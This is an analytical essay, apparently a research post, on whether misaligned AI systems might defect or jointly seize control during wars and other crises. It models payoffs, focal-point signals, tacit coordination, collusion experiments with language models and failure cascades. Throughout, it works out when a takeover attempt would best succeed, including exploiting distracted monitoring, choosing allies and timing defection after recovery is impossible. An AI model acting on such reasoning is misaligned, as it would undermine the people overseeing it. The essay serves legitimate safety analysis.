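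A crisis could put a misaligned AI system in the same position as a declining state. Suppose that people and the system are dividing 100 units, that a fight between them would destroy 20, and that the system's chance of winning is 0.45 during a war and 0.2 afterwards. During the war, the system can expect 36 units from fighting, so an offer of 45 should satisfy it. People would keep 55, more than the 44 they could expect from a fight. Once the war ends, the system can expect only 16 from fighting, so people could cut its share to just over 16 and it would have no better option than to accept.

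If the system expects people to go back on the deal, it is choosing between 36 now and about 16 later, so it fights, although both sides would have preferred the original offer. This can happen without malice, since a minister could make the promise sincerely in wartime, then lose the next election and be unable to keep it.

People could try to make the promise binding by handing over something they can't take back, such as control of a data centre or the power to block a shutdown, but that would permanently strengthen the system. Goldstein discusses this problem for off-switches. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, so a bargain over the switch also affects who will win the next dispute. He compares the switch to territory such as the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground gives a military advantage.

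How quickly the advantage disappears also matters. According to research Goldstein cites, rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their bargain when power shifts gradually, but sudden shifts are more dangerous. Crises often end suddenly. Engineers can be back at work within days of a ceasefire, and restoring a network connection can bring back all the monitoring at once.

However, in Goldstein's paper, AI is the rising power because its capabilities keep improving, and people are the declining side with a motive to strike early. He adds that AI systems might anticipate this and strike first. But a rising power usually does better by waiting, so it is unclear why AI systems that expect to be much stronger in five years would risk defecting during a war this year.

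AI as a whole may be gaining power while each particular system's prospects decline. Companies replace their models often, and a system gains little from a stronger successor with different aims. Suppose a system could defect now, during a distracting war, and gain an average of 45 units. Or it could wait five years for a 70% chance of gaining 100 if it is still in service, and nothing if it has been replaced. If r is its chance of still being in service, waiting yields an average of 70r units, which exceeds 45 only if r is above about 64%. A model that its developer will probably retire within a year or two is unlikely to have that high a chance.

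If the successor shares the old system's aims, the old system loses little by being retired and can wait. Similar aims across generations of models would therefore make defection during any given crisis less likely, but a later and larger attempt more likely. Retraining each generation to have different aims would have the opposite effect. Developers would see more early attempts, many by systems too weak to succeed, and could learn from them.

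### What works against defection in a crisis

A war can distract people from their AI systems, but some crises make people more vigilant. A country that expects sabotage checks who has access to its power stations, changes passwords and posts extra guards. These precautions are meant for enemy agents, but they would hinder a defecting AI system too. Operators also cut connections, and AI systems on a military network with no outside link can reach fewer machines and have fewer places to copy themselves. During a power shortage, a grid company might cut off data centres before hospitals, which could shut down AI systems that no one suspected.

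Staff also become less patient with odd behaviour in an emergency, at least where they have an alternative. A bank that would normally spend a week investigating a strange payment might freeze the whole system within minutes during a cyberattack. All of this lowers p. How far it outweighs the loss of monitoring depends on what people focus on, which will mostly be the enemy.

AI systems also need electricity, chips and people who can repair things. The best recent evidence of how war affects these comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing provider. Another drone landed near a third AWS facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and that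 water from firefighting did further harm. Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

Within two days of the drone strikes, AWS expected a long recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, though it was still working on two others in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond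 recovery in Bahrain*, describes a permanent loss of customer data in both countries.

An AI system that had seized those buildings in March would have gained very little. One of the world's richest companies, with its own engineers and strong reasons to repair the buildings, could not get some of them running again in more than six months. A defecting system would have needed people it had just turned against to make the same repairs. The fall of S from 100 to 60 represents this kind of loss. A war that spread to Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, could push S much lower.

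The strikes are also relevant to p. A few drones put data centres out of action permanently. The fences, cameras and guards at data centres are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, and Mike Chapple, an IT professor at Notre Dame, told Chan that such facilities are hard to hide. A government that had lost control of the AI systems in a data centre could attack it as Iran did or, more simply, cut the power cable.

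But destroying one region's machines would not destroy a system that also ran elsewhere. The disruption in March stayed fairly local, and AWS, which had 39 regions that month, says most customers have since been able to set up again in other regions from backups or copied data. A trained model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. People who wanted to stop a widely copied system by force would have to attack many sites at once, in several countries, and Goldstein points out that some of these sites are in or near cities. They would also destroy the computers that their own banks and hospitals use.

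Data centres could also become harder to attack. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* mentions that the UAE is considering underground data centres, which would protect AI systems from an enemy's drones and, to some extent, from those of their own government.

AI systems will need human repair crews less as robots and other AI systems take over the work, as they have in Christiano's scenario. This automation shrinks the recovery margin and also removes one of the main reasons for an AI system not to defect, so it would be unwise to rely on the need for human crews as a deterrent for long. Even then, a system would need other systems to keep the power on, and those might have aims of their own.

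### Why don't world leaders all launch coups?

In 2019, Richard Ngo and Wei Dai argued about these incentives in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Ngo did not see why influence-seeking systems would stop following the rules once the world could no longer recover from a joint failure. The systems with the most influence would have the most to lose, he wrote, so they should police one another and strengthen the safeguards against catastrophe. He compared them to national leaders. The world may already be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, yet nobody expects this. He argued that it would become likely only if the leaders could coordinate strongly and make commitments that still bound them after the coups.

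In terms of the payoff condition, Ngo's point is that C is high for influential systems. A system that holds 60 of 100 units, and would lose them all by failing, needs more than a 60% chance of success to gain by defecting. If it held only 5 units, it would need more than a 5% chance. The systems most willing to risk defecting are therefore those that would contribute least to a takeover.

Dai replied that he wasn't sure either, but that causing a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way to gain influence than working within the rules. The systems might expect people to unite eventually and take back what they had lost. They might also expect to seize a lot of human property in the confusion. If Dai is right about the first reason, an influential system's C is lower than it looks, because it includes the risk that people will reclaim its influence in peacetime.

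He also doubted that a joint failure required strong coordination. During China's Warlord Era, which began in 1916, many military commanders became warlords at about the same time without any elaborate agreement. In his view, the leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups mostly because they don't see how a coup would let them advance their own values more than they already can.

The Chinese case fits the payoff condition well. As the central government weakened, loyalty to it brought a commander less (a lower C) and disloyalty carried less risk of punishment (a higher F). Each commander's threshold for defecting fell for the same reason, so many could defect without a shared plan. This makes the case an example of correlated failure more than of coordinated defection. But the commanders had soldiers, land and taxes of their own, while most AI systems run on machines that somebody else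 owns and supplies. The warlords also spent years fighting each other, which suggests that the payoff from successful defection (S) was not very high.

Research on coups partly supports both men. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* distinguishes disposition (whether people want to seize power) from opportunity (whether they can). In four decades of data from 150 countries, the military's influence in government was the best predictor of coup risk, more than six times as important as the next factor. This is evidence against the idea that influential actors have too much to lose. Influence raises C, as Ngo argued, but it also raises p, and in these data the second effect seems to be larger. However, each of these coups was carried out by one group in one country, so they provide little evidence about whether most of a country's institutions would rebel together.

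Ngo's next comment narrowed the disagreement. For him, the key issue was whether a set of influence-seeking systems that could cause a catastrophe, and would benefit from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. If each system had about as much power as a company has now, he thought this would be difficult. If each had about as much as a country, it would be fairly easy. (How one system could judge what the others will do is a separate problem, and the hardest part of the scenario.)

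Dai asked whether Ngo didn't expect that point to arrive sooner or later if alignment remained unsolved. The main alternative Dai saw was hardly better. The systems might not bother with a catastrophe because they expected to end up controlling nearly everything anyway. In that case C is close to S, the threshold is close to 1, and the systems behave perfectly while people lose control of the future. Ngo answered that he was mostly questioning whether things would go badly in this particular way. He thought the point would probably arrive, but he was very unsure. It depended, among other things, on whether attack or defence had the advantage, how many of the powerful systems were mostly aligned, whether influence-seeking systems were risk-neutral, and how compatible their preferences were with ours.

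Ngo was right about a gap in the 2019 essay. Even if a joint failure would be unrecoverable, that alone does not give anyone a reason to cause one. Dai was right that a common shock can change many actors' incentives at once. Neither considered how long the change would last, which matters because a temporary opportunity gives a system more reason to act than a permanent one.

### Hanson's objection from the economics of agency

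The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader objection in the spring of 2019, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. In economics, an agent is someone paid to act for another person, the principal. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often earn a little extra, called an agency rent, and the principal may also get less than they wanted.

Hanson argued that what we lose to AI agents' self-interest should grow roughly in proportion to the work they do. If they do twice as much for us, we lose about twice as much and still come out ahead. He took Christiano to be predicting that more capable agents would leave us worse off in absolute terms, even catastrophically so, and he knew of nothing in a very large literature to support this. Economists' standard models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in them are usually modest. He gave the example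 of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

Hanson also says that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, when principals and agents are more impatient, and when agents can coordinate more easily. Several of these conditions are typical of a crisis such as a war, which brings secrecy, confusion and haste. So even on Hanson's terms, a crisis should increase the losses, although his argument doesn't imply that they would be catastrophic.

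Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in May 2019 with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England became king at twelve, the age in Hanson's example. His protector deposed him, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong also mentioned China's Guangxu Emperor, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, though he was 27 by then.

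Armstrong argued that economists study agents who work under strong institutions, where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal. In politics, where that protection often fails, agents have betrayed their principals completely. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if institutions can restrain AI agents, which is the point in dispute.

A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little, since advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. To show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, one would need to compare how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones. The objection is fair, and Armstrong had said there was no reason to look only at children. His examples are better evidence that weak institutions are dangerous than that clever advisers are, and weak institutions are what matter in the crisis scenario.

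Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson gave a more technical reply in February 2020. They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. AI systems would earn ordinary rents and gradually gain influence from them. The disaster would come later, when they used that influence for their own ends. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer. The shooting is bad for the employer, but an economist measuring agency rents would not count it. The literature that Hanson cites covers how much agents can extract, but hardly covers what they do with those gains afterwards.

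Carlier and Davidson also searched extensively for economic models in which the agent is more capable than the principal, consulting specialists in contract theory, and found two. Most models assume that a court will enforce any contract, and their results often change completely when an assumption changes. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither supports Christiano's scenario nor counts against it. That seems right, and it removes Hanson's objection.

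They were less worried about enforcement than Armstrong, because if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using the systems. Wherever people do use AI systems, then, enforcement probably works. This is a good argument about a stable world, but in a crisis enforcement could fail within a week, after working well enough for years that everyone had come to depend on the systems. People would then notice the problem when they were least able to stop using the systems.

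Carlier and Davidson suggested military security as a closer comparison than employment, since guards have sometimes assassinated the leaders they protected. Guards are armed, trusted and close to the ruler every day, and almost all stay loyal. Historians could check whether guards turn on their rulers more often in wartime, and whether they do it when the ruler is weakest or when their own posts are about to disappear. This would at least show how people have behaved when a crisis changed what they gained by staying loyal.

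## A crisis as a signal that every system can see

A misaligned system's chance of success depends mostly on how many other systems defect at the same moment. A war could cut the number needed, for example from 60 to 30, but that would not help a system that defected alone. Asking other systems whether they would defect is dangerous because the system doesn't know which of them share its aims. It would be exposed if it messaged the wrong one or if a person later found the message in a log.

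An event that every AI system can see might let them defect at the same time without communicating. If each system expects the others to defect when a war breaks out, each has a reason to defect then too.

### Choosing the same number without talking

People often coordinate without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Players who choose at random win, on average, once in a hundred tries. Real players do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The prize is no bigger for these numbers than for 37, but they stand out, and each player expects the other to notice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, and many people now call them Schelling points.

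Christiano said in his 2023 talk that when a joint takeover would be easy, a small number of defections might quickly make it clear where the Schelling point is. The signal in that case is the behavior of other AI systems. A crisis could act earlier, by giving the first few systems a common reason to defect.

A focal point has to stand out to everyone in the same way. Aharon and colleagues point out that if one player finds the first of two options far more striking and the other finds the second more striking, no single focal point exists. A misaligned system would have to guess what stands out to systems that other companies trained, when none of them can safely mention defection.

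### What the event has to be like

An event must meet four conditions to serve as a signal for many AI systems to defect at once. All the systems must see it, and each must know that the others have seen it. It must be rare enough to single out one moment. The systems must also all interpret it the same way.

The condition about knowing what others have seen is easy to overlook. Consider again the office staff who would strike over a missed payday. If each of them finds the money missing while checking their bank account at home, each may assume the bank made a mistake with their account and go to work. If the manager announces in the canteen that nobody will get paid, the strike can start the next morning. In both cases every employee knows their own pay is missing, but only those who hear the announcement know that everyone else knows it too.

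The table gives rough judgements on how well each kind of crisis meets the conditions.

| | War between major powers | Natural disaster | Large cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems see it | Most do, if they receive news | Nearby systems do, others only if it is huge | Often not, since victims may keep quiet |
| Each knows the others see it | Largely | Only for the largest disasters | Rarely |
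| Rare | Yes, though smaller wars are common | Only the largest | Only the largest |
| Read the same way | Fairly well, once fighting starts | Poorly, since it has no obvious bearing on who controls AI | Poorly, since it may look like an ordinary fault |

War is the best signal of the three, but even a war might not reach every system. A language model's information about the world comes from its training data, which ends before its release, and from what its users and tools show it. An agent that schedules deliveries might receive only reports of late trucks during the first week of a war. A large event is also hard to stage in a test, so seeing one could suggest to a system that its situation is real.

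People see the signal too, so an AI company that takes Christiano's scenario seriously could put extra staff on monitoring the day a war starts. Systems that understood this would expect closer scrutiny just as they received the signal to act. A secret signal would avoid this problem, but the systems would have to communicate to agree on one.

A war is not a particularly good signal by these four conditions alone. The first day of a new decade is visible to any system with a clock, comes once in ten years and cannot be misread. But a war, unlike a date, can also make people less able to stop a defection. Fewer systems are then needed for it to succeed, so each has more reason to expect others to act on the signal.

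### Which crisis counts?

Some war, flood or cyberattack is nearly always under way, and some crises are worse than others, so a system waiting for "a crisis" still has to decide how bad it must be.

Suppose that 100 misaligned systems each plan to act in the first crisis that reaches a severity they have chosen, on a scale from 1 to 10. Ten have chosen 1, ten have chosen 2, and so on up to 10, and a takeover needs 60 systems. A crisis of severity 3 leads 30 systems to act. They fail, and people remove them, leaving the 70 that chose levels from 4 to 10. A crisis of severity 6 would have led 60 systems to act if it had come first, but now it would lead only 30 to act. It would take a crisis of severity 9 for 60 to act.

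Small crises are more common than large ones, so a small one will usually come first. If the systems disagree about which crisis is the signal to defect, they will split into groups too small to win, and the first group to act will warn people that such systems exist. This protection would be lost if all 100 were copies of one model with one rule. None would defect in a crisis of severity 3, and all would defect together in a worse one.

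A crisis that passes without a joint defection also sets a precedent. The war with Iran began in February 2026 without any known joint defection, so in the next regional war a system has some reason to expect the others to keep working. After enough such crises, only an unprecedented event, such as a full-scale war between nuclear powers, would stand out as a signal. That may never happen, and it would destroy much of what the systems could hope to gain.

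The simplest rule would be to act in the first large crisis. The systems could easily agree on this without talking, but they would be acting early, when people are most able to recover. A better rule for the systems would be to act in the first large crisis after recovery has become impossible, but no public event marks that point, and each system would have its own estimate of when it came.

### Investors deciding whether to run

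Economists have studied a similar problem for decades in bank runs, where a bank can fail because each depositor withdraws for fear that the others will. Danielsson and Uthemann adapt a standard model of this kind of problem to a market in which some investors are people and some are AI systems. Each investor chooses to run, by selling or withdrawing funds, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the market's strength, which is the largest share it can withstand. A market with a strength of 0.4 survives as long as fewer than 40% of investors run.

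| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −c | b − c |

Here c is the cost of staying, such as the interest on money borrowed to hold an investment, and b is the gain if no crisis occurs. Each investor has only an estimate of the market's strength and can't be sure what the others will do. In models of this type, an investor on the borderline between running and staying treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. If the market's strength is s, this investor therefore puts its chance of surviving at s, and staying is worth s × b − c on average. That is zero when s = c/b. A crisis occurs only when s is below this threshold.

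Danielsson and Uthemann describe three ways in which AI changes the outcome. One is better information, which makes investors behave more uniformly. Suppose the threshold c/b is 0.5 and the market's strength is 0.52, just high enough to avoid a crisis. If investors' estimates are spread evenly up to 0.1 either side of the true strength, 40% of them estimate it at below 0.5 and run, though no crisis follows. If AI narrows the spread to 0.01 either side, nobody runs. At a strength of 0.48, the same improvement raises the share who run from 60% to 100%. The threshold is still 0.5, but a small drop in strength from just above it to just below it now takes the market from no investors running to all of them running.

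The model also covers common information. If all investors see the same public estimate, and it is precise enough compared with their private ones, everyone staying and everyone running can both be equilibria in the same market. The public estimate then lets investors settle on one of them without any contact. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to strengthen this effect because AI systems rely on similar data, methods and designs. This is the part of the model that most resembles a crisis acting as a signal.

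But more shared information doesn't always make runs larger. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) analyzes a bank run with two depositors. Once their information is similar enough, the largest expected number of runners falls, because the worst equilibrium no longer exists.

The remaining mechanism is speed. A person who tries to run gets out in time with probability p, while an AI investor always does. If m is the share of investors that are AI, the crisis threshold becomes

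(c/b) × [(1 − m) × p + m]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. The results below use c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6.

| AI share of investors | Share who get out if all try | Crisis threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.30 |
| Half | 80% | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.50 |

A market with a strength of 0.45 is safe when all or half of the investors are people, but it collapses when all of them are AI systems, even though neither the market nor anyone's preferences have changed.

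### From running to defecting

Some of this carries over to AI systems that might defect. Each system's best choice also depends on how many others make the same choice, and a public event can shape what each expects of the others. With better information they would behave more alike, and a small change in people's ability to respond could then make the difference between full compliance and mass defection. Systems that can act within minutes also leave people less time to stop them one by one.

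A bank run differs greatly from AI systems defecting together. Investors can withdraw their money openly and legally, and come back the following week. They also need no shared aim, because each leaves the failing bank to protect their own savings. By contrast, AI systems that defect together must each want something a takeover would bring and expect to get some of it.

Uncertainty about what the others will do also gives investors a reason to run, but it gives AI systems a reason to keep working. Running is the safe choice for an investor because it pays the same whatever the others do, while staying is a gamble. For an AI system, complying is the safe choice and defecting is the gamble.

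The table shows how much this depends on the number of misaligned systems. It gives a misaligned system's estimate of the chance that enough systems will defect for a takeover, assuming again that this takes 60 of 100 systems in calm times and 30 in a war. Like the investor on the borderline, the system is assumed to treat every number of defectors, from zero to the total number of misaligned systems, as equally likely.

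| Misaligned systems out of 100 | Calm, 60 needed | War, 30 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25% | 63% |
| 50 | 0% | 40% |
| 40 | 0% | 25% |

With the payoffs used earlier, defecting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40% in calm times or above 30% during a distracting war. None of these systems would defect in calm times. During the war, they would defect if 50 or 80 of the 100 were misaligned, but not if only 40 were, even though 40 would be enough to win.

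A misaligned system would not know whether others were misaligned too, since they would all look loyal. *Would we see it coming*, an essay on the website LessWrong, simulates agents that are privately misaligned but conform in public as long as the rest do. Anyone who measures the group's overall behaviour sees no misalignment. Then a small "spark" leads a few agents to reveal themselves, the agents that need the least encouragement follow, and within a few rounds the visible misalignment matches the true level. A crisis could be such a spark, but the simulation assumes that agents follow once enough others have moved, so it is not evidence that real AI systems would do so.

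A public commitment could also help prevent a run. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks set up support that starts automatically when prices fall by a fixed amount. AI investors that knew this would have no reason to settle on a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. Similarly, if governments announced that certain controls on AI would tighten automatically when a war began, every system that saw the war begin would also know that defecting had become harder.

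### Language models in a simulated bank run

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put language models in the investors' position. Fifteen depositors, all run by the same model, had money in one bank for twelve rounds. They could not communicate or see one another's choices, and knew only the state of the bank one round earlier. The bank would survive if enough depositors left their money in, but every withdrawal could force it to sell assets at a loss. Seven models each played five times, and the bank failed in 77% of the games. In a second setting, eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew a company's loans, and the company defaulted in 83% of the games.

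No one had told the models to cause trouble. When Fu and colleagues made the economic conditions more favourable, the bank still survived only 3 of 20 games. Four of the seven models failed to save the bank in any game, while DeepSeek's model saved it every time but let the company default in all five of its loan games.

Without communication, most of the models could not keep coordinating on leaving their money in the bank, even when all fifteen depositors were copies of one model and all would have benefited. This is bad news for finance but mildly reassuring about coordinated defection, because leaving money in the bank resembles defecting. Both are gambles that give the best result only if enough others do the same.

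The simulation's design made it harder for depositors to leave their money in. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew. A depositor that reported 10% in every round would have had a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds. Fu and colleagues also chose conditions that made failure likely but not certain.

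Groups coordinated much better when members could see each other's commitments. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw, the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Across all settings and types of agreement, groups that committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% for groups that committed 10% or less. If this applies to misaligned systems, being able to make binding promises to each other would help them coordinate more than a public event would.

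*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a simulation based on the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, had a less uniform result. About 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, as did 35% of insured ones. One classic theory predicts that either 24% or 100% will withdraw, and another predicts more than 99%. If language models responded to a crisis this unevenly, many would keep working while others defected, though an 81% defection rate would still be more than enough in most of the examples above.

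### Can language models find the same focal point?

Aharon and colleagues tested focal points by comparing more than 20 models with people who had answered the same multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, relative to chance. A score of 1 means no better than chance, and on a question with five options, a score of 2.5 means that two players match half the time.

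When players knew they had to match a partner, people in Nottingham scored 2.18. Meta's Llama models scored 2.50 with each other, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 2.14. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.85, Llama 2.24 and Qwen 1.92. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families did. When Aharon and colleagues pooled several families, people in Nottingham did clearly better than the models.

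The models' choices often differed from people's. Asked to choose between 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Given four American states and Ontario, people chose Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever place came first in the list. More reasoning didn't help, and in some settings it made matching worse. So AI systems may not recognize a signal that seems obvious to people, and people monitoring these systems may watch for the wrong events.

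Choosing from a printed list is also much easier than choosing a moment in history. The list shows every option at once, and "take the first" is a simple rule. Misaligned systems would see crises one at a time, without knowing what would come next, and they could lose everything if they guessed wrong.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple two-player games. Most of the results come from each model playing against itself. In one of the games, the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain from choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Without communication, the models chose the same option in 47% of cases, slightly less often than two players tossing coins would. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 68% of cases and GPT-5 Nano in 23%. Misaligned systems with different aims would be in a similar position, since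 they might all prefer a takeover to no takeover and still disagree about when it should start and who should end up in charge.

When the players had no such disagreement, they succeeded much more often, in about 80% of cases. Part of that success came from the order of the options. In a version that showed the payoffs as numbers, the average fell by 10.5 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, though it fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all the games, pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average than pairs of the same model.

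The Stag Hunt is the game most like joint defection. Each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that gives a better result only if the other player also takes it. The models reached the better joint result in 57% of cases, with GPT-5.2 at 31% and Gemini 3 Flash at 85%. But the risky option in these scenarios was good for society, such as adopting a safe practice. A model might choose it for that reason and still refuse to join a takeover, so the figures are weak evidence about defection.

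A neutral mediator that privately recommended an action to each player helped most. It raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, more than letting the players exchange messages did. Like a mediator's advice, a crisis comes from outside, but it doesn't recommend an action, so the systems would have to work out for themselves that it was a signal to defect.

### Finding allies

Willingness to collude is separate from skill at matching choices. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered language models secret help in four-player games. In one, a bluffing card game, a model could accept a private channel to one other player, or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. The models were told that this was unfair to the others, and they faced no penalty for refusing. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98%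 of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer when Zeng and Rudzicz called the tools "unfair". With neutral descriptions of the same tools, the two models accepted between 49% and 100% of offers, depending on the model and the tool. The wording also affected some newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 accepted every neutral offer of the private channel. When the offer called it unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 never did and Claude Opus 5 always did.

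In the card game, four small open models played with the tools. Once two players shared a private channel, they challenged 31% of possible bluffs, down from 98%, because they had agreed not to challenge each other. The alliances raised their average score from about 10 points a game to 32.

The models had more trouble choosing a partner. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of secret hints, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 97% and 95% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% and 5% of their offers led to an alliance. A bad choice of partner carried no penalty in the game, but in a real conspiracy the refusing system could report the invitation to people. This is why a public signal that requires no invitation would be so useful to misaligned systems.

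These experiments skip the hardest step, because the experimenters provided the secret channel and suggested using it. The players were also competing for points in a game, where many people would consider tricks acceptable. The results show that many models will join a small secret alliance when someone offers one, but not that they would look for allies against the people they work for.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exchanged messages and one cited what its peers were doing as a reason to continue. AI systems that can communicate unnoticed don't need a war as a signal to act. Monitoring their messages would take away this easier way to coordinate and leave them with public signals, which experiments suggest they read unreliably.

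That unreliability may not last. Anthropic reports that agents still have trouble treating each other as separate, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, which is close to what coordinated defection would require. It also considers it crucial that agents learn to coordinate, because autonomous agents are becoming more common and working in more demanding settings. Training them to do this would probably also make them better at guessing what other AI systems will do in a crisis.

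## How failures spread during a crisis

AI systems can fail together without a signal, a shared aim or any expectations about one another, if each failure causes the next. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes such a cascade, in which a local shock is "compounded into a larger disturbance" as more systems fail. He doesn't explain how failures would spread between systems, or why they wouldn't die out, as most disturbances do.

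### From one hospital to the next

Suppose that during a flood, a hospital's ordering agent buys the same drugs three times because it receives no confirmation. A wholesaler's AI system counts the triple order as real demand, reserves the stock and raises the price. Agents at hospitals far from the river detect the higher price and shrinking stock, and order early. These agents are working correctly on the information they have, but the first agent's duplicate orders have distorted that information.

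Failures can also spread through a shared service. If the wholesaler's software goes down, every hospital and pharmacy that orders through it loses its supply, including those that had no contact with the flooded hospital.

Repair capacity can also run out. Suppose the region has two technicians who understand the ordering software, and each can fix two hospitals a day. A single faulty agent causes trouble for a few hours, but if forty are faulty, the last hospital waits ten days, and its agent may send out bad orders the whole time.

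Frightened people add to the damage. Pharmacists hoard antibiotics, drivers refuse to enter the region, and cleaners stay at home because the payroll system has failed and they doubt they will be paid. But people also stop failures from spreading. A pharmacist can end the cascade on the first morning by phoning the wholesaler to report a mistaken order.

### When ten failures become a thousand

Whether a cascade dies out depends mostly on one number. Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If n systems fail at first, they cause n × m more, which cause n × m² more, and so on. When m is below 1, the total is

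n + n × m + n × m² + … = n / (1 − m)

A simple way to think about m is to suppose that d other systems depend on each system, and that people or safeguards stop a failure from reaching any one of them with probability c. Then

m = d × (1 − c)

The table takes d = 5 and starts with ten failures.

| Chance of stopping each spread (c) | Further failures per failure (m) | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
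| 90% | 0.5 | 20 |
| 84% | 0.8 | 50 |
| 82% | 0.9 | 100 |
| 80.2% | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 80% or less | 1 or more | No fixed limit |

Safeguards that work nine times in ten limit the damage to 20 systems, but if they work only eight times in ten, failures spread until something changes or few systems are left to fail. A small loss of vigilance can therefore greatly increase the damage, and an engineer who has only seen cascades of 20 would have little reason to expect this.

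A crisis lowers c because staff are busy, spare stock is gone and nobody has time to question an odd order. It can also raise d, since everyone turns to the few suppliers that still work. c also falls as more systems fail, because two technicians may easily contain ten failures but be overwhelmed by fifty. A shock that hits many systems at once therefore raises n and can also push m above 1, so a common cause, such as a shared model, can start a cascade that a single fault would not.

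Chance also affects whether a cascade dies out. Suppose each failure causes 1.5 more on average (m = 1.5), with the number varying randomly according to a Poisson distribution. A cascade that starts with one failure still dies out 42% of the time, while one that starts with ten dies out about once in 6,000 times.

Some effects of a crisis lower m, such as cut connections and warier staff, which would also hinder a defecting system. Spare stock, manual procedures and limits on what one system will accept from another also lower m, as long as they still work during the crisis. Failures can spread without the systems predicting one another, whereas the investors in Danielsson and Uthemann's model run because they expect others to run.

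### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs turned a decline in the US stock market into a crash within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces, with light edits, the two federal market regulators' summary of their investigation. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled investors, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index, had fallen by more than half since the morning, to $2.65 billion.

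At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time they took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If each contract the program sold led to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell another 0.09 × k contracts, so m would be above 1 whenever k was more than about 11. Nobody has measured k, but volume clearly no longer reflected real demand. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded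 over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

By then the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes, and offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. According to Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but regulators also concluded that the pause had worked.

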